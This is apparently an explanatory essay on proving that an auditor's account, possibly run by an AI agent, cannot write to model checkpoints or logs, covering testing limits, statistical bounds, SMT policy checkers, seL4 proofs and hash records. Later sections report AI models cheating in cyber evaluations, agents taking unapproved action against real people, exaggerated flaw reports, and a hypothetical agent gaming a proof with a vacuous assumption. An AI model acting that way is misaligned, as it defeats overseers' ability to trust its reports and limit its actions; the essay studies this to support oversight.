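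Testers can observe real effects on the live system by placing a worthless decoy file beside the real checkpoints, with the same permissions and labels, and trying to change it. The company should make backups first and leave out actions that affect a whole folder, which are safer to try on the replica. The decoy also needs to be the right size, for the same reason as the stand-in files. Some policies contain rules for individual files, which could treat a decoy differently from the checkpoint next to it.

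## What passing a finite set of tests does and does not show

If a tester logs in as auditor-1 and changes one decoy file, the claim that the account cannot write is false. Even if the system refuses 720 attempts in a row, the claim may still be false, because the 721st could succeed. Refusals prove the claim only under extra assumptions about the system. Without those assumptions, refusals are still evidence, but their strength depends on who is making the requests.

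### Two systems that pass the same tests

Suppose a company has two storage systems. System A rejects every write from an auditor. System B also rejects them at first, but after three rejections in one session it marks its policy server as faulty and switches to a backup server. The backup still has last year's policy, which let auditors write.

| Write attempt in one session | System A | System B |
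|---|---|---|
| First | Refused | Refused |
| Second | Refused | Refused |
| Third | Refused | Refused |
| Fourth | Refused | File changed |

A suite whose longest test has three requests cannot tell these systems apart. Hashing the file after each request would not help, because B changes nothing until the fourth request. Both systems would also pass the 720-test suite in the previous section, since each of its tests makes a single attempt.

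A test with four writes would expose B, but it would miss a system that switches after the fourth refusal. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) make the general point in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. A faulty system that behaves correctly for the first N requests and differently afterwards will pass any suite whose longest test has N requests, however large N is.

The mathematician Edward Moore gave the classic example in 1956, a machine that works like a combination lock. It behaves normally unless someone enters one particular sequence. With 20 types of request and a combination of six, there are

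20⁶ = 64,000,000

sequences to try, yet the lock only has to remember how many correct entries it has received so far. A very simple fault can therefore be extremely hard to find from outside. Harrison and colleagues showed that no general algorithm can decide safety even for someone who has all of a system's rules, and a tester who sees only the replies knows much less than that.

### When a finite set of tests is enough

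Tests can prove that auditors can read but never write if the system accepts only a finite number of different requests and treats each one the same way regardless of what came before it. For example, 50 tests would be enough for a gateway with 50 fixed commands and no memory.

Real requests are rarely so limited, because they contain file names, sizes and text. There are about 209 billion possible names of eight lower-case letters, and a fault could affect just one of them. A company can reduce the number of possible requests by making auditors pick files by number from a fixed list. It also has to show that the gateway has no memory. Testing can't show this, as system B demonstrates, so the evidence has to come from how the engineers built the gateway.

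A system with memory can still be testable if somebody knows an upper limit on the number of its internal states. An internal state is everything the system has stored that could affect what it does next. System A has one state. System B has four, one each for zero, one and two refusals and one for having switched to the backup.

A limit on the number of states helps because a system with few states can count only a small number of requests. If a system is supposed to have one state and has at most four, three requests or fewer can reach any of them, so any wrong reply can be triggered within four requests. A tester who tries every sequence of four requests, checking the file after each, will find the fault if there is one.

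### The method of Vasilevskii and Chow

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Tsun Chow in 1978 independently worked out how to build such a suite for a specification with several states. Chow was checking designs on paper at Bell Laboratories (*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, 1978), but testers now use the same method on running systems.

The specification has to be a finite-state machine, which lists the states a system can be in and gives the reply and next state for every request in each state. For example, a gateway might have two states, logged out and logged in, and accept four requests: log in, log out, read and write. Reads work only in the logged-in state, and writes are refused in both. Here, the reply includes whether the file's hash has changed.

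Each test has three parts:

1. An opening sequence takes the system to one of the specified states. Here it is either nothing or "log in".
2. A middle sequence explores from there. The suite includes every possible sequence up to a certain length.
3. A closing sequence identifies the state the system has ended up in. Here a single read is enough, because it works in one state and fails in the other.

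If A is the set of opening sequences, I the set of requests, W the set of closing sequences and k the number of extra states that the tester allows for, the suite is

A · I^(≤ k+1) · W,

where the dots mean joining sequences together, and the middle term stands for every sequence of up to k + 1 requests.

If the gateway has no extra states, it needs only seven tests, once the tester drops those that repeat the start of another. Three stay logged out: log out then read, read then read, and write then read. Each of the other four logs in, makes a different one of the four requests (log in, log out, read or write), and finishes with a read.

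Suppose the gateway has a fault. After refusing a write from a logged-in auditor, it enters a hidden third state in which reads work as usual but a second write succeeds. All seven tests pass, because none of them contains two writes. Allowing for one extra state raises the suite to 28 tests, one of which exposes the fault by logging in, writing twice and reading. Each further state multiplies the number of tests by four, to 112 and then 448.

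Chow's proof shows why the middle sequences need be no longer than this. The closing sequences can tell all the specified states apart, so they sort the states of any system that passes into at least that many groups. If two states in the same group behave differently, putting one more request in front of the closing sequences must split some group. If it didn't, longer sequences couldn't split one either. A system with k extra states allows at most k such splits, because by then every state is in a group of its own.

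Chow tried the method by hand on three designs, each time assuming that the correct version had no more states than the design he was testing.

| Design | States | Types of input | Test sequences | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics command language | 7 | 18 | About 400 | Eight errors |
| Process control module | 5 | 4 | 48 | One subtle error |
| Telephone switching module | 11 | 5 | 135 | No errors in the few sequences checked |

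A much simpler suite, which uses every transition between states at least once, would also have caught the errors in the graphics language, but it could have missed the one in the process control module. The telephone system originally had 23 states, 13 inputs and seven on/off variables, and Chow had to split and simplify it before the method became manageable.

The number of sequences to test rises steeply with the number of request types. The following figures are for the longest middle sequences from a single specified state, with 20 request types. The times are based on five minutes per sequence, as for the 720 tests.

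| Extra states allowed | Middle sequences | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 | 400 | 33 hours |
| 2 | 8,000 | 28 days |
| 3 | 160,000 | 18 months |

A tester has to repeat this from every specified state, often with several closing sequences. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the general rule that the number of tests grows at most in proportion to the square of the number of specified states, multiplied by the number of request types raised to the power k + 1. Running tests on many replicas at once would save time, but twenty times as many replicas would let the tester cover only one more extra state.

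### Whether anyone could justify a limit for a cloud platform

Chow left the limit on the number of states to "human judgment", usually based on the design at hand. He applied the limit to the correct version of the design, whereas later researchers apply it to the system under test. In either case, if the real system has even one more state than the tester allowed for, it can pass every test and still be faulty.

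A small limit on the number of states is not believable for a cloud platform. Vaandrager and Melse argue that there is typically no sensible way to justify one for a system that the tester sees only from outside, since every additional on/off variable can double the number of states. Thirty such variables allow over a billion states, and thirty is a very low estimate for a cloud storage service, which keeps track of sessions, cached permissions, half-finished uploads and the actions of every other customer.

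The method also assumes that the tester can reset the system before each test, that the same requests always get the same replies, and that nobody alters the system during testing. All three assumptions fail on a cloud platform. For example, a new login does not clear every cache, and a reply can depend on which of several servers answers.

To find an assumption that is easier to defend, Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting how far away the hidden states are, instead of how many there are. The tester assumes that the system can reach every state from a specified one within k requests. Their example models the software that handles internet connections in the FreeBSD operating system, using 55 states and 13 types of input. With k set to 2, the older assumption covers systems of up to 57 states, while theirs covers some with as many as 9,309. Several established methods, including Chow's,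 already provide this stronger guarantee, so testers don't need to run more tests to get it.

This is an improvement, and it suits access control fairly well because many misconfigurations are only a step or two from normal use. It still excludes long combination locks. It also excludes faults that depend on something other than the auditor's requests, such as the script that runs on Friday night, unless the tester can move the replica's clock and treat "a week passes" as another kind of request.

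Another approach is to test a single requirement instead of full agreement with the specification. A read-only claim is one such requirement, and checking it doesn't involve testing whether, for example, the gateway words its error messages correctly. *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines* (2021) shows how to build a test suite for one requirement. In its example, four tests establish that a three-state system meets the requirement, although a fifth reveals that the system differs from its specification in some other way. The reduction in tests is small, and the proof still needs a limit on the number of states. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Junges and Rot, 2024) reduces the number of tests by adding plausible assumptions about how the system works, but each assumption then needs to be justified.

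The method is most promising for a small gateway built for the audit. If the gateway has a short list of commands and keeps almost nothing in memory, an engineer can read the source code, count the variables and justify a limit. The company would then rely on the code as well as the tests, and it would still need a separate argument that every request to the storage goes through the gateway.

### What random tests show about the failure rate

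A company that cannot justify a limit can still use statistics. Suppose testers draw requests at random from the kinds that auditors actually make, and let p be the probability that a request drawn in this way changes protected data. If the draws are independent, the probability that N tests all come back clean is

(1 − p)^N.

To get an upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence, find the value at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

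(1 − p)^N = 0.05
N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

With 720 clean tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate p is about 0.4 per cent. If p were higher than that, 720 clean tests in a row would occur less than one time in twenty. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this particular system is safe.

The 720 tests in the previous section would not strictly justify the 0.4 per cent figure, because they try every listed combination once rather than randomly sampling what auditors do. They provide stronger evidence about the listed combinations than that figure implies, but none about requests missing from the list.

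A rate of 0.4 per cent is also much too high to be reassuring. At that rate, an auditor who made 1,000 requests would have a 98 per cent chance of changing something at least once, and an AI agent can make 1,000 requests in an afternoon. If an audit involves 50,000 requests and the company wants the chance of any accidental write to be below 1 per cent, the rate has to be under 1 in 5 million. Supporting that claim takes 15 million tests without a single write, which would take almost six months at one test per second.

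Engineers who build aircraft controls face a more extreme version of the same difficulty. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that standard statistical methods need an impractical amount of testing to establish the failure rates such software requires. For passenger aircraft, the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is about one in a billion flight hours. By the 3/N rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

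Butler and Finelli also question the practice of combining several imperfect safeguards and multiplying their failure rates. If an account policy and a read-only mount each fail once in 1,000 attempts, both fail on the same attempt once in a million only if their failures are independent. The two researchers found that assumption problematic for separately written versions of the same program. In an audit, one stolen administrator login could defeat both the policy and the mount.

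Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similarly discouraging result in 1993 by asking what a clean record predicts. Someone who begins with no opinion about p, and treats all values as equally likely, should put the chance that the next s tests are also clean at

(N + 1) ÷ (N + 1 + s).

After 720 clean tests, the chance that the next 720 will also be clean is 721 ÷ 1,441, or about one half. A long clean record therefore gives only about even odds of another clean run of the same length. Someone with good reasons to trust the design could start from a more favourable opinion, but most of their confidence would then come from those reasons rather than from the tests. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

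### When somebody chooses the request

The 3/N bound applies to requests that resemble the ones tested, which might include an auditor's honest mistakes. But an auditor who wants to alter a log will search for a request that works, so the average failure rate over all requests is irrelevant.

Suppose a developer once added a maintenance feature to the storage system, and any request that contains a certain secret 64-bit value can overwrite a file. There are

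2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹

possible values. If a tester sends a billion requests with different values, the probability of finding the path is

10⁹ ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹,

or about 5 in 100 billion. The billion clean tests would support a failure rate below 3 in a billion, and that would be correct. But somebody who knew the value could overwrite a file at the first attempt.

Auditors have an unusually good chance of learning such a value, because it may be in a file they are allowed to read, as access keys sometimes are. The more a company lets its auditors read, the less their requests will resemble random ones.

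An attacker who has not found the value may also do far better than guessing at random. Suppose the system compares the value one byte at a time and takes slightly longer to refuse a request whose first byte is right. The attacker can then find each of the eight bytes separately, with at most

8 × 256 = 2,048

guesses. A tester who records only whether the system refused each request would throw away the information that makes this attack possible.

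### Changes after the tests

A test result describes the system on the day of the test. If an engineer later adds auditor-1 to a project group that can write to checkpoints, 720 clean results from the week before don't apply to the changed system. The statistical bound no longer holds either, because it assumes that p stays the same.

The company can freeze its own policy during the audit and rerun the suite after every change it makes. But its cloud provider updates the underlying software on its own schedule and may not announce small changes. Running a short suite every night would reveal common faults within a day, though someone may have exploited them by then.

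### AI agents as attackers and testers

A clean test result loses value as attackers improve, even if the system doesn't change. This happened quickly in 2026, when AI agents began to find routes that specialists had overlooked.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a two-week exercise in which frontier models attacked a staging copy of AISI's own research platform. The platform runs on Amazon's cloud, and the copy held no real data. The attacking agent started with an ordinary researcher's access, and its goals included reaching other researchers' data. An external auditor with a login and a place to run code is in a quite similar position.

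The agents found several serious, previously unknown flaws. The most striking let an ordinary user get into other people's workloads and data by chaining five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for under £150. The agents could work out what each flaw made possible and use it for the next step, so they did not have to try every sequence of five requests. That would take 3.2 million attempts with only 20 types of request, and a real platform has far more. A large number of possible combinations therefore gives little protection against these agents.

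AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, provides an unusually clean comparison between testers on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never took control of the network. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every run they completed. A company that had tested this network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen every attack fail, but this would have been weak evidence that other models would fail too.

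The network also contained a mistake its makers did not know about. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. A faulty router setting nevertheless let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services directly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the network and had expected it to withstand every model released in 2026.

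The result is limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse and some of the network's usual protections, and no security team was watching for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh warning against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the missing security team matters much less when a tester is checking whether a write path exists.

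How far a clean result should change someone's mind depends on how likely the tester was to find a path if there was one. Call that probability d. If a company starts out thinking that a write path is as likely as not, then after a clean test the probability that one exists is

(1 − d) ÷ (2 − d).

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some figures for d. Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models, had both generations look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The last two columns below apply the formula to the models' success rates.

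| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol's success | GPT-6 Astra's success | Chance a path remains after a clean test by Sol | After a clean test by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 46% | 27% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 46% | 41% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 45% | 38% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

These are only illustrations, because finding a flaw in a product is a different task from finding a write path in a company's storage settings, and a company could run the model many times. They do show why old results now count for less. A test in which the older model found nothing was very weak evidence that there was nothing to find. The same result from the newer model is considerably stronger evidence if the remaining faults are easy to find, but it is no evidence against a fault as difficult as Irregular's hardest challenges.

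Engadget reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to regard any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. For read-only access, it would be sensible to go further and repeat the search whenever a much stronger model appears, even if the company has changed nothing. This would add little to the price of an audit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168.

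AI testers can report flaws unreliably and act without approval. In AISI's cloud exercise, having a model read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but an experienced engineer found that many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Because the reports had to be sorted, this approach took the most human time. AISI has also reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that in one incident agents under test took unapproved action against real people and organisations. A company should therefore run such agents on an isolated replica, and give no weight to an agent's claim that it succeeded or searched everywhere.

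### The faults that tests do catch

Most of the faults that would let an auditor write are probably much simpler than a secret value or a five-step chain. Somebody puts an account in the wrong group, leaves an old role in place, or forgets that the web console and the programming interface have separate permissions. An ordinary test suite finds these faults reliably and with little effort. They are also the faults most likely to let an honest auditor's AI agent overwrite a file by mistake.

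Figures from real attacks give this view some support. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises the NCSC's annual report for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote access services. The figures cover only detected break-ins, so subtle ones are probably underrepresented. An auditor also starts with a valid account, so does not need the other three routes.

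Systematic tests can be useful even when their assumptions fail. Vaandrager and Melse cite experiments by Felix Hübner, Wen-ling Huang and Jan Peleska, who planted faults in software for a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Suites built by Chow's method and a closely related method found considerably more of these faults than random testing did, including some that the suites were not guaranteed to detect. A company that cannot justify assuming at most two extra states may therefore still have good reason to run the tests designed for that limit, as long as it reports them as a thorough search and not as a proof.

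## Proving that no write path exists

Testers try requests one at a time, so they can never try every file name an auditor might use. A proof can cover them all because it is based on the rules that decide requests, not on the system's replies. For an access policy, a computer can often find such a proof in a fraction of a second. Proving that the software underneath enforces the policy is much harder, though researchers have done it for one small operating system kernel.

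### A three-rule policy worked by hand

Suppose a company keeps checkpoints, logs and disposable copies in one store, and writes three rules for auditor-1:

1. Allow auditor-1 to read any file.
2. Allow auditor-1 to write to any file whose path contains "copy".
3. Refuse any write by auditor-1 to a file in the folder "checkpoints/".

The system allows a request if at least one "allow" rule covers it and no "refuse" rule does. Rule 2 makes an exception to read-only access so that the auditor can fine-tune disposable copies. Rule 3 is there in case somebody accidentally gives a real checkpoint a name that rule 2 covers.

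Each request has an account p, an action a and a file path r. A rule becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests it covers. In the table, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The last row, F, describes what the company wants to rule out.

| Name | Formula |
|---|---|
| R₁ | p = auditor-1 ∧ a = read |
| R₂ | p = auditor-1 ∧ a = write ∧ r contains "copy" |
| R₃ | p = auditor-1 ∧ a = write ∧ r begins with "checkpoints/" |
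| F | p = auditor-1 ∧ a = write ∧ (r begins with "checkpoints/" ∨ r begins with "logs/") |

With ¬ for "not", the policy allows a forbidden write if some choice of p, a and r makes this formula true:

(R₁ ∨ R₂) ∧ ¬R₃ ∧ F.

F requires the account to be auditor-1 and the action to be a write. R₁ is false for writes, so R₂ has to be true, which means that the path contains "copy". R₃ has to be false, so the path cannot begin with "checkpoints/". That leaves only

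r begins with "logs/" ∧ r contains "copy".

The path "logs/copy" meets both conditions. The policy therefore lets auditor-1 write to a log, and the request (auditor-1, write, "logs/copy") is a counterexample to the claim of read-only access. This fault matters in practice because a company might well put "copy" in the name of a log about an agent that tried to copy its own weights. The 720 tests described earlier would miss it unless the tester's stand-in log had "copy" in its name.

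The company can fix the policy by limiting rule 2 to paths that begin with "scratch/". A forbidden write would then need a path that begins with "scratch/" and also with "logs/" or "checkpoints/", which is impossible for a path of any length.

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same work automatically. It searches for values that make a formula true, using built-in rules for text, numbers and network addresses. If it finds some, it can return them as a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, it reports the formula as unsatisfiable, which for a formula like this one proves that the policy never allows the write.

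### Amazon's policy checkers

Amazon runs such checks on a very large scale. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) built for its own policy language. Users set an upper limit on access by writing a second policy, without having to write formulas, and Zelkova checks whether the policy being tested ever allows a request that the second does not. For auditor-1, the limit would allow everything except writes to checkpoints and logs.

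An example from the Zelkova paper shows how easily a policy condition can allow writes by mistake. The policy lets anyone send messages to a queue as long as any source named in the request is approved. A request that names no source meets this condition because there is nothing to check, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks the policy as open to anyone.

Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on a million randomly chosen questions, and it answered 99 per cent of them within 160 milliseconds. At the time, services were calling it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. The rare hard cases involve patterns with several wildcards, which stand for any text. Two leading solvers could not work out whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, so Amazon wrote its own solver for such patterns. Zelkova returns "unknown" when it runs out of time or meets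 a feature it cannot handle. A company that relies on it for an audit should treat "unknown" as a failure.

With Zelkova, somebody still has to think of the right question. IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service built on Zelkova, instead condenses a complicated policy into a short list of statements about who has access to a resource, as *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* explains. An administrator then decides whether each statement matches what the company intended. A statement about auditor-1's access to the logs could reveal a mistake that nobody had thought to look for.

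Checking each policy separately is unreliable when several apply to one request. Suppose the company's storage policy gives write access to an auditing firm as a whole, and the firm's administrator adds a policy that passes that access on to auditor-1. The storage policy does not mention auditor-1, so a check of that policy alone misses the write access that the two policies together give the account. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case to show that combining the results of separate checks can give the wrong answer.

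Barnett and colleagues' own tool models how AWS combines policies of different types. It answers 99 per cent of questions within 349 milliseconds and handles about two million questions a week. The tool is only useful if its model matches the software that decides real requests, and AWS keeps that software's code secret. Barnett and colleagues therefore compared the model with the software on about 1,500 cases, covering every combination of policy type and outcome. The model and the software agreed every time, and the tests also revealed two cases that Amazon's public documentation did not describe correctly. This is good evidence that the model is right, but it comes from a finite set of tests, and any proof that uses the model depends on them.

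### Cedar

AWS designed a newer policy language, Cedar, with such analysis in mind. *Cedar* (2024) proves that the translation from Cedar into solver formulas is sound, complete and decidable. Soundness means that if the solver finds no forbidden request, the policy allows none. Completeness means that the policy allows every request the solver reports. Decidability means that a solver can always reach an answer in principle, though not necessarily quickly. The designers achieved this by limiting what policies can express, and they describe it as the first such result for a non-trivial policy language.

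Cedar's developers also modeled the language in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof). They proved properties of the model and used random tests to compare it with the code that customers run. The link between the proof and the running software depends on testing here too, but Cedar is open source, so outsiders can repeat the tests.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that a solver compares two Cedar policies by searching for a request together with a set of application data, such as records of who belongs to which group. An unrestricted search would include cases where auditor-1 is also in the engineers' group, and would report any write this allowed. The company could then add a rule that denies writes by auditors, whatever other groups they belong to. It could instead restrict the search to today's memberships, but the proof would then hold only while those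 memberships stay the same.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. If a rule forbids writes to files labelled "original" and a checkpoint has no label, the rule causes an error for that checkpoint. Cedar then ignores the rule, and a broader rule may allow the write. Cedar has a validator that looks for such mistakes before a policy goes into use, so a company should require every policy in the audit to pass it.

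AWS has released open-source tools for this kind of analysis, so auditors could rerun the audited company's proof on their own computers. AWS notes that most development teams test specific questions, such as whether Alice can view a document, which catches only obvious problems.

### Proofs about policies that will change

Each of these proofs applies to one fixed policy. In *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (March 2026), Gheorghiu looks for properties that remain true whatever rules people add later.

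The obvious statement, that auditor-1 has no permission to write, is not robust in this sense. It is true only because no rule grants the permission yet, and somebody could add one next week. Gheorghiu uses a stronger kind of prohibition. In an audit, the company would add a rule under which, if auditor-1 ever gets permission to write to a checkpoint, every statement in the system becomes true, including that everyone may do everything. Gheorghiu calls a policy in that state corrupt. If P is the present policy and w is the permission to write, the prohibition means that

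for every policy Q that contains all of P's rules, if Q grants w, then Q is corrupt.

Any later policy that isn't corrupt therefore denies auditor-1 the permission. But an engineer could still add a rule that grants it, so the company would still have to check every new version, using software that rejects corrupt ones.

The method can also handle decisions that nobody has made yet. For example, if an auditing firm doesn't know which of three employees will get the account, the company could check all three in advance. If a fourth candidate appeared, it would need to check only that person.

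The main limitation is that people may only add rules. If somebody deletes a rule that blocks writes, the guarantee no longer applies, and careless deletion is a danger during an audit. Gheorghiu has also not yet implemented the method. For a single auditor's account, it seems simpler to run a solver on every proposed change and block any that would allow a write. Barnett and colleagues describe a tool inside Amazon that does something similar for policies covering a whole organisation. Gheorghiu's approach could be more useful where several parties each maintain part of a policy.

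### The integrity proof for seL4

Even a perfect policy can fail if the kernel does not enforce it, as happened with Dirty Pipe in Linux. Linux is far too big for anyone to have proved it free of such flaws. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code because it leaves jobs such as file storage and networking to separate programs.

By 2009, researchers had proved that the C code of the seL4 kernel does what a formal specification describes. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) puts the effort at 11 person-years, with 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), Sewell, Winwood and colleagues proved that the kernel prevents unauthorised writes.

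Their proof divides everything on the machine into components, such as the auditor's programs and the weights. A policy lists the rights that each component has over the others. Sewell and colleagues proved two theorems about what happens when a program asks the kernel to do something:

- Integrity: the only changes that result are ones the policy allows that program's component to make.
- Authority confinement: no component ends up with more rights than the policy gives it.

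*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, 2014) explains that, under the first theorem, a component with only a read right over some memory cannot use that right to change anything there.

The theorems cover sequences of any length. Let integrity(p, s, s′) mean that policy p allows every difference between the machine's state s and its later state s′. Sewell and colleagues proved that

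integrity(p, s₀, s₁) ∧ integrity(p, s₁, s₂) ⇒ integrity(p, s₀, s₂).

If each request makes only permitted changes, so does any sequence of requests, however long. The second theorem ensures that the policy still describes everyone's rights at each step. A storage system that allows a write after three refusals would fail such a proof because the step that allows the write breaks the rule, and nobody would have to guess how long a test sequence must be to catch it.

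The theorems apply only if the auditor's component does not have full control over another component and cannot give rights to one outside its own group. Sewell and colleagues illustrate the restriction with a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks at a time. A small program that switches between the networks needs access to both, so the theorems don't cover it, and somebody has to prove separately that it behaves properly. Even a perfect integrity proof would not rule out the attack through the weekly report script, because the account that runs the script is allowed to write to the checkpoint.

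The 2011 proof took four months and about 10 person-months of work, although Klein's later account gives 7.4. It is 10,500 lines long. The researchers found no way to break integrity and did not have to change the kernel. The work went quickly because they could reason about the specification, which is much simpler than the code, and then use the earlier proof to show that the result also held for the C code.

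A later secrecy proof comes close to noninterference, the strongest of the three meanings of "read-only". It shows that information moves between components only in the directions a policy allows. If the policy lets information pass from the weights to the auditor but not back by any route, the auditor's actions cannot affect the weights. Klein reports that the proof took about 41 person-months and does not cover information carried by the timing of events. In 2026 the seL4 Foundation announced in *seL4 News* that the secrecy proof was also complete for 64-bit Arm processors.

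### What the seL4 proof assumes

The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, lists most of the proof's assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. Klein adds the assumption about configuration, and Heiser adds the limit to a single processor core.

| Assumption | What could go wrong in an audit |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as described | Memory disturbance could still flip a bit in the weights |
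| About 340 lines of low-level code for Arm chips are correct | A fault there could let a program past the kernel's protections |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound state | The proof begins only after start-up, so an early fault could undermine it |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or behave properly | GPUs, disks and network cards normally access memory this way |
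| The system starts with the rights that the policy describes | An auditor who gets a write right by mistake at the start will keep it |
| The kernel runs on one core | Servers usually have dozens |

Some versions of seL4 reduce the risk of a bad configuration. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a start-up program that reads a list of who should have which rights and provably sets up the system to match. Direct memory access is a more serious problem for AI companies. Most computers have hardware that can limit which memory a device may reach, but according to the Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions accounts for that hardware.

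An AI company therefore can't get this guarantee for a training cluster by installing seL4 on it. A more realistic use of seL4 would be on a small gateway that forwards only read requests. Even a gateway needs a network card, so someone would have to verify the software that controls the card or accept the risk of leaving it unverified.

### Paths outside the model

A proof covers a model of the system, so an auditor may still find a write path through something the model leaves out. This could happen with the corrected three-rule policy, because its formula treats a file path as plain text and counts "scratch/../logs/run-1" as a path in the scratch folder. In many file systems, ".." means "go up one folder". If a program between the auditor and the store interprets the path that way, the write changes a log, even though the solver's result is correct for the formula.

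A policy proof would have missed the Kubernetes flaw for a similar reason, since the mistake was in the program that enforced the policy, not in the policy.

Klein names three ways security proofs fail. The logic may be wrong, the assumptions may be unrealistic, or the theorem may not mean what people thought it meant. Proof assistants make logical errors very unlikely, but they can't help with the other two problems.

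Supporters of proofs reply that a proof reduces what people have to trust and identifies what is left. The seL4 Foundation argues that a complete list of assumptions lets people examine a few small, specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines of code. Nobody can list everything that 720 clean tests failed to cover, but an auditor who reads the table above knows to ask about network cards and start-up code.

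The kernel's history supports this argument. The foundation says that in more than 15 years nobody has found a defect in the verified code that contradicts the proofs, while small defects have turned up in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. In 2026 it released version 17.0.0 after an audit of the parts that the proofs don't cover, and it thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. The record for the verified code looks slightly better than it is, because a failure caused by a false assumption isn't counted as a defect in that code. Still, the record suggests that reviewers are right to focus on what the proofs don't cover.

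A list of assumptions can be incomplete. For the part of the proof about how the kernel views its own memory, the foundation admits that users must trust that the researchers found all the necessary conditions. Most companies would find it much harder to list the assumptions behind a cloud platform, since they don't know everything that runs on it.

### Whether AI makes such proofs affordable

Policy proofs already take little effort, but people have so far written proofs about code largely by hand. Heiser calls that process labour-intensive and says it makes sense only for software that many people will reuse. A company's storage system is a poor candidate because engineers change it all the time.

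A gateway built for audits is a better candidate for proof. Heiser says that proof effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so if a gateway's specification were a tenth as long as seL4's, the proof might take a hundredth of seL4's 11 person-years, or about six weeks of one person's time. This is only a rough estimate. Heiser also reports that automatic tools look capable of verifying simple components, many of which have fewer than 500 lines of code.

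AI could reduce the cost further. AI models now write machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so they should be able to do much of the work of proving software correct. The company would not need to trust the model, because the proof assistant checks every step of a proof no matter who wrote it. It is still unclear how much cheaper AI has made proofs for storage and access systems.

Even if proofs took less work to produce, a person would still need to read what has been proved. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to prove that auditor-1 cannot change a checkpoint. The agent could make the proof easy by assuming that auditor-1 never sends a write request. The proof assistant would accept the proof because the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it would be useless for the audit.

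## Checking afterwards whether anything was written

A proof that no write path exists covers everything an auditor could do. After an audit, a company can also make a weaker claim, that the data did not in fact change. In the notation used earlier, where W(q) is the checkpoint's contents in state q, this claim covers only the state q₁ at the end of the audit, not every state the system could reach:

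W(q₁) = W(q₀).

The company can check whether anything was written by comparing hashes of the weights and logs from before and after the audit. It doesn't need a list of the system's states, programs or policies to do this, because a write through an unknown kernel flaw changes the hash just as a write through a badly worded policy does. But the check finds damage only after it has happened, so the company needs a backup to restore from. It also gives little assurance about the next audit, because a write path that nobody used this time is still there.

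### Lodging a hash before the audit

The company and the auditor first agree on exactly which versions of which files the promise covers. Both sides then hash the files, preferably on separate machines, and confirm that their results match. They record the file names, versions, hashes and time, and give the record to a party that neither side controls. When the audit ends, they hash the files again and compare the results with the record.

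The outside party matters because the company and the auditor may later disagree. If the company held the only record, it could alter a checkpoint after the audit, change the record to match and blame the auditor. The company could also dispute a record that only the auditor held. The outside party learns almost nothing about the model, since nobody can work back from a 32-byte hash to the weights. Publishing the hash can serve the same purpose, and *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) suggests printing such hashes in a newspaper.

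The final hash should come from a machine on which the auditor's code has never run, because a program that controls a computer can make it report any hash. The lodged record can reveal only changes made after its date, so if somebody swapped the checkpoint the night before, later hashes would still match it.
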